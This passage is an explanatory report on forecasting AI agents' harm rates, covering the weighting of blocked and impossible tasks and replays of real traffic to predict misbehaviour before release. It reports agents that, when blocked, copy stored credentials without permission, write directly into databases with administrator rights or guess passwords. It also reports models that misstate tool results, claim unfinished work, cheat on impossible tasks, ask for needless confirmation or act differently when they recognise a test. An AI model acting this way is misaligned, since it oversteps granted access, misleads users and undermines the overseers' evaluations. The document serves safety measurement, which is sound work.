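It may be possible to choose the safer of two models without knowing the exact frequencies. Suppose model A causes harm on 1% of solvable tasks and 20% of impossible ones, while model B causes harm on 2% and 10%. If *w* is the share of impossible tasks, the expected deployment harm rates are

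- model A: 1% × (1 − *w*) + 20% × *w* = 1% + 19% × *w*
- model B: 2% × (1 − *w*) + 10% × *w* = 2% + 8% × *w*

The two models are equally safe when 11 × *w* = 1, so *w* = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Model A is safer if impossible tasks are less common than that, and model B is safer if they are more common. A company that is confident its share of impossible tasks is below 5% can choose model A without measuring that share more precisely.

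In general, the models swap rank at

*w* = *d* / (*d* + *e*),

where *d* is model A's advantage on solvable tasks and *e* is model B's advantage on impossible ones. If one model is safer on both types, it is safer at every frequency.

The ranking of two models tested by Shang and colleagues may depend on how often a safe option exists. Claude Opus 4.6 chose an unsafe action in 5.4% of situations with a safe option and 32.1% of those without one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 7.0% and 26.8%. At these rates, the two models would tie if about 23% of situations had no safe option. About half of the situations in *AURA-Eval* have none, so Sonnet does better overall, with 16.9% unsafe actions compared with 18.8% for Opus. In a deployment where only 5% have none, Opus would do better, with about 6.7% compared with 8.0% for Sonnet.

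The evidence for this swap is weak, because Opus's advantage when a safe option exists amounts to about ten of 625 situations and could easily be due to chance. If Opus has no real advantage there, Sonnet is at least as safe at every frequency. The calculation also applies to critical moments chosen by the researchers, so the 23% cannot be compared with a share of sessions.

Reweighting often leaves the order of models unchanged. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) recalculated language models' scores on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, using three sets of weights. The leading model's score ranged from 77.6% to 79.7%, but the ranking stayed the same. Rankings are stable when the better model is better at nearly everything. A stable ranking is less certain for harm rates, because the persistence that helps a model on solvable tasks may also make it do badly on impossible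 ones.

### What if the frequencies change?

One objection to the method is that frequency weights can become outdated, because they depend on the model, its users and the environment, all of which can change.

Users give better models harder tasks, which can make blocked tasks more common even if the environment stays the same. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of meeting a lasting barrier. A task with ten actions then has a 1% chance of being blocked, and a task with 100 actions has a 9.5% chance. So if users give a better model tasks ten times as long, blocked tasks become almost ten times as common.

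Users also retry failed tasks. If 2% of distinct tasks are impossible, and users run those three times on average and all other tasks 1.1 times, impossible tasks make up 5.3% of runs. If the harm rate is measured per run, a weight of 2% would be too low by more than half.

Permission settings also create blocked tasks. If stricter settings raise the share of sessions with a persistent barrier from 0.5% to 5%, the estimated number of unsafe requests rises from 195 to 1,945 per million. The stricter settings may also stop more of those requests from succeeding, so the company could see more attempts but less damage. This is another reason to total attempted and completed harm separately.

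A measure that changes agents' behaviour can also change how often they meet barriers. In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder 30B's harness a monitor that pointed out evidence of a barrier and offered a template for asking for help. The agent escalated in 42.5% of runs with a barrier, compared with 16.3% without the monitor. The researchers removed the barrier after each accepted request, and the share of tasks the agent eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. In a real organisation, someone who repairs a folder's permissions after such a request also removes the barrier for later sessions.

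The mix of tools in a dataset can change within months. Claude Code accounted for 85% of the sessions in the April 2026 release of *SWE-chat* and 68.8% in the September release. The collection grew from 205 to 707 repositories between releases, so individual developers may not have switched tools. But an average harm rate weighted by the April shares would no longer fit the September data.

A company can re-estimate the weights for each deployment without repeating the experiments. After it changes its model or permissions, it can label a new sample of requests and combine the new weights with existing harm rates for the model it now uses. Researchers can help by publishing the harm rate for each type of task as well as the total, so that others can apply their own frequencies.

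Keeping the two factors separate also makes it possible to explain a change in the total. Suppose blocked tasks rise from 2% to 5% of the work while the harm rate on them falls from 4% to 2%. Harm from blocked tasks then rises from 0.08% to 0.10% of all runs. Someone who saw only the total might think the agent had become slightly more dangerous, although it behaved better on blocked tasks. Multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other shows that the higher frequency added 0.09 percentage points and the better behaviour removed 0.07. Demographers use the same method to explain differences in death rates.

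New weights are not enough if the tasks within a type have also changed. For example, blocked tasks may at first have mostly involved read-only test folders, and later production systems with valuable credentials. A harm rate measured on the test folders may not apply to the production systems. The company would then have to split the type in two and run new experiments on the production tasks.

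## Replaying real traffic to test the estimates

The weighted sum takes its frequencies from one source and its harm rates from another, so a mismatch between them can go unnoticed. A company with records of past requests can check the total more directly by giving those requests to the new model and counting how often it does harm. The requests contain blocked, impossible and ordinary tasks in the proportions users brought them, so the company doesn't have to estimate the weights.

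### How a replay works

OpenAI, which announced this method in June 2026, calls it deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
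3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

In the invented session about an online shop, the developer's second request was to run the database tests. A replay of that request would keep the earlier conversation and the date column the old agent had added, and the new model would then try to run the tests. The replay can test whether the new model guesses a password only if the replayed database refuses the connection, as the original did.

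Each replay covers a single response, which for an agent can include hundreds of tool calls, and leaves out what the agent does after the user replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about a tool's results. The test excluded traffic from Codex and the API, so it provides little evidence about coding agents.

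They first checked how well the replay predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 92% and the difficult prompts in 54%.

Those percentages come from 13 cases, of which the replay got 12 right and the difficult prompts 7. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Because nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, the results for all 27 comparable cases are also relevant. The replay was right in 20 of them (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%).

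The replay also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by separating common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones, and assuming that each rate will stay the same can do that too.

For GPT-5.4, the replay scored no better on average than that simple assumption (p = 0.66), although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The table shows five of the forecasts, per 100,000 responses.

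| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts as true while reasoning that they are not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

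In the first row, the replay predicted a threefold increase that nobody could have predicted from the old rate alone. The worst error is in the last row, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The team registered forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April before looking at the outcomes. They then corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured the replay. The replay did not significantly beat the old rates at any of these stages.

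According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The password guessing that Chen, Zhao and colleagues observed is probably common enough to measure, but something like the deletion of PocketOS's database may be too rare.

### Changed requests and unfaithful environments

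A forecast can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This replay used the requests GPT-5.4 had actually received, so any gap between the replayed and real rates came from the environment or from chance. They measured the effect of changed requests by comparing this replay with one based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

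The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves real users.

Later figures suggest an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives a median environment error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though some of the errors for the latter were still too large to be chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

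An unfaithful environment is a particular problem for blocked tasks, because the environment is what blocks them. If the original agent could not write to a folder and the replayed agent can, the task is no longer blocked, and the forecast omits any harm the new model would have done in response to the obstacle. Williams and colleagues write that "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment", but they don't report a rate.

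Impossible tasks should be easier to replay. If a request contradicts a test, a saved copy of the conversation and the code preserves the contradiction.

A simulation designed for another purpose may remove all obstacles. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents before release. In these tests, tools that would change something in the bank's systems return made-up responses in the correct format. The tests caught faulty tool calls, but they didn't cover how the real systems behave or how the agent would react if those systems refused a request or timed out.

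Changes in what users ask for could matter more for agents than they did in these chat conversations. A replay gives the new model the tasks that users gave the old one. If users give a better agent longer tasks, the replay will contain too few blocked tasks. When OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built for long-running work, it saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and it paused access.

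Using the most recent conversations can reduce this error. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

### Replaying coding agents with simulated tools

Coding agents' sessions are harder to replay because their tool calls read and change files, servers and accounts. Rebuilding all of these is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model produce the tools' responses.

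They used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could draw on four aids:

- **The original session:** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including a failed connection.
- **The code as it was at the time:** The simulator can run commands on a copy and return the real output.
- **A database of past tool calls:** It shows what responses from each tool usually look like.
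- **Read-only access to network services:** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a language model the real and the simulated ending of a session and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, it would pick the simulated one half the time. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real rates.

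An average of 49.5% is weak evidence about blocked tasks, because there may be few of them. If 2% of sessions were blocked and the simulator got every one of those wrong, it could still score 49%. The original session is also less useful when the new model acts differently. Suppose the old agent was refused an edit and stopped, but the new one tries to change the folder's permissions. The record doesn't show how the original machine would have responded, and the command may succeed on a copy of the code even though it would have failed on that machine.

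The choice of sessions may also leave out blocked tasks. The researchers could use only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, and sessions that failed because of an unreachable server or a broken workspace may be less likely to meet that condition.

OpenAI has since used the method for two releases. The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of a similar size when it monitored real internal use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures for the real increase, and some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

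Several of the cases OpenAI describes began with an obstacle. In one case from the monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol, a job could not read its files in the cloud, so the agent searched for stored credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay in which the agent had to add test users to a workspace. The agent was denied access through the normal route and tried to write the users directly into the database with administrator rights. OpenAI chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show what share of severe actions came from blocked tasks.

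The Astra report also gives results from both a laboratory test and a replay. In the laboratory test, agents ran into access errors and similar barriers, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. In the replay of 54,218 internal tasks, severe actions were far rarer for both models, and Astra's rate was about half of Sol's. Astra appeared safer in both, but the difference was larger in the laboratory test.

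The ranking also depends on the kind of harm. The monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials. Almost all the unsafe runs in *ImpasseBench* involved credentials, so a fall in total flags would be weak evidence that such runs will become less common.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could serve as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users shared in return for free access.

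The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Grading without access to the models' reasoning, as an outsider would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

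Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates. They report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour, so the finding that forecasts were worse for these six kinds is more trustworthy than the ratio itself.

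WildChat could not supply a rate for blocked tasks because about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Public coding sessions, such as those in *SWE-chat*, would be a better starting point, but someone with access to private traffic would first have to check whether these sessions predict real rates.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

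A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real ones. The rate for conventional tests, which included impossible coding tasks, was 98.9% to 100%, depending on the group of tests.

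This is a good reason to doubt that harm rates on impossible tasks carry over unchanged to real use. It doesn't show that the rates are wrong, for several reasons:

- The model classified finished records after someone had asked it to look for tests. An agent busy with a task may never consider the question. In the tests of misaligned behaviour, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs.
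- The model also recognised nearly all runs on SWE-bench, even though its bugs are real. It mostly relied on the format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py". Recognition alone therefore can't explain why agents cheat on impossible tasks but not on ordinary ones.
- The bias could go either way. An agent may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake, as Claude mostly did in Anthropic's three incidents.

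This problem affects comparisons within an experiment less than it affects absolute rates. If agents recognise the test equally often with and without an escalation tool, the tool's effect may still hold in real use, even if both harm rates are too high or too low.

Obstacles can make a model suspect a test. When Astra reasoned about how it would be graded on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that failing tools and unexpectedly edited files trigger such suspicions in real use as well as in replays. If that is right, agents on blocked tasks may behave more similarly in the laboratory and in real use than the gap between 98.9% and 5.38% suggests.

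Replays of coding sessions are also easier to recognise than replays of chats. OpenAI found signs that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of Astra's replayed sessions, 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation. Astra's advantage over Sol remained when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had expressed this suspicion.

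### Sampling blocked tasks more heavily

A random sample of sessions contains few blocked ones. If 2% of sessions are blocked, a replay of 10,000 would include about 200, too few to measure their harm rate well. Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could oversample cases where harm is likely and then correct for the oversampling, which means applying importance weights to real sessions.

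In an invented example, a company has records of a million sessions and has classified 20,000 (2%) as blocked. It replays 5,000 sessions from each group:

| | Blocked | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on record | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Sessions replayed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sessions that each replay stands for | 4 | 196 |
| Harmful replays | 200 | 5 |
| Estimated harmful sessions | 800 | 980 |

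The estimate is 1,780 harmful sessions per million, 800 from blocked sessions and 980 from ordinary ones. More than half of the total therefore rests on five harmful replays of ordinary sessions. One more such replay would raise the total by 196, the same increase as 49 more harmful replays of blocked sessions.

If harmful sessions are rare and independent, the standard error of each part is roughly its weight times the square root of its number of harmful replays. That gives 4 × √200 ≈ 57 for blocked sessions and 196 × √5 ≈ 438 for the others. The standard error of the total is √(57² + 438²) ≈ 442, and the five harmful replays in the second group contribute about 98% of the variance. Their uncertainty alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 to 3,100.

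Someone should read those five records before anyone relies on the total, because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless session in 2,000 would produce two or three such cases through error alone.

The best way to divide the 10,000 replays depends on what the company wants to know. The table assumes true harm rates of 4% for blocked sessions and 0.1% for the others.

| Blocked sessions replayed | Other sessions replayed | Standard error of the total, per million | Standard error of the harm rate on blocked sessions |
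|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (as in a random sample) | 9,800 | About 420 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 1,100 | 8,900 | About 350 | 0.6 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | About 440 | 0.3 points |

The equal split estimates the total slightly less accurately than a plain random sample does. The estimate is most accurate when about 1,100 of the replayed sessions are blocked and the rest are ordinary. The equal split is useful mainly for measuring the harm rate on blocked sessions precisely.

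The company has to sort the sessions before it draws the sample, and it will missort some. These errors don't bias the total as long as each replay is weighted according to the group it was drawn from, because a missorted session still has a known chance of selection. They do affect the harm rate for the "blocked" group, which would include some ordinary sessions and lack some blocked ones.

That harm rate is the one to compare with the laboratory rate. In the example, 200 harmful replays out of 5,000 give 4%, with a plausible range of about 3.5% to 4.5%. If the same model had a laboratory rate of 10%, with the same instructions and definition of harm, the laboratory tasks may be harsher than real ones, or the simulator may have removed the obstacles. Reading a few dozen replays to see whether the agent met the original obstacle would help show which explanation is right.
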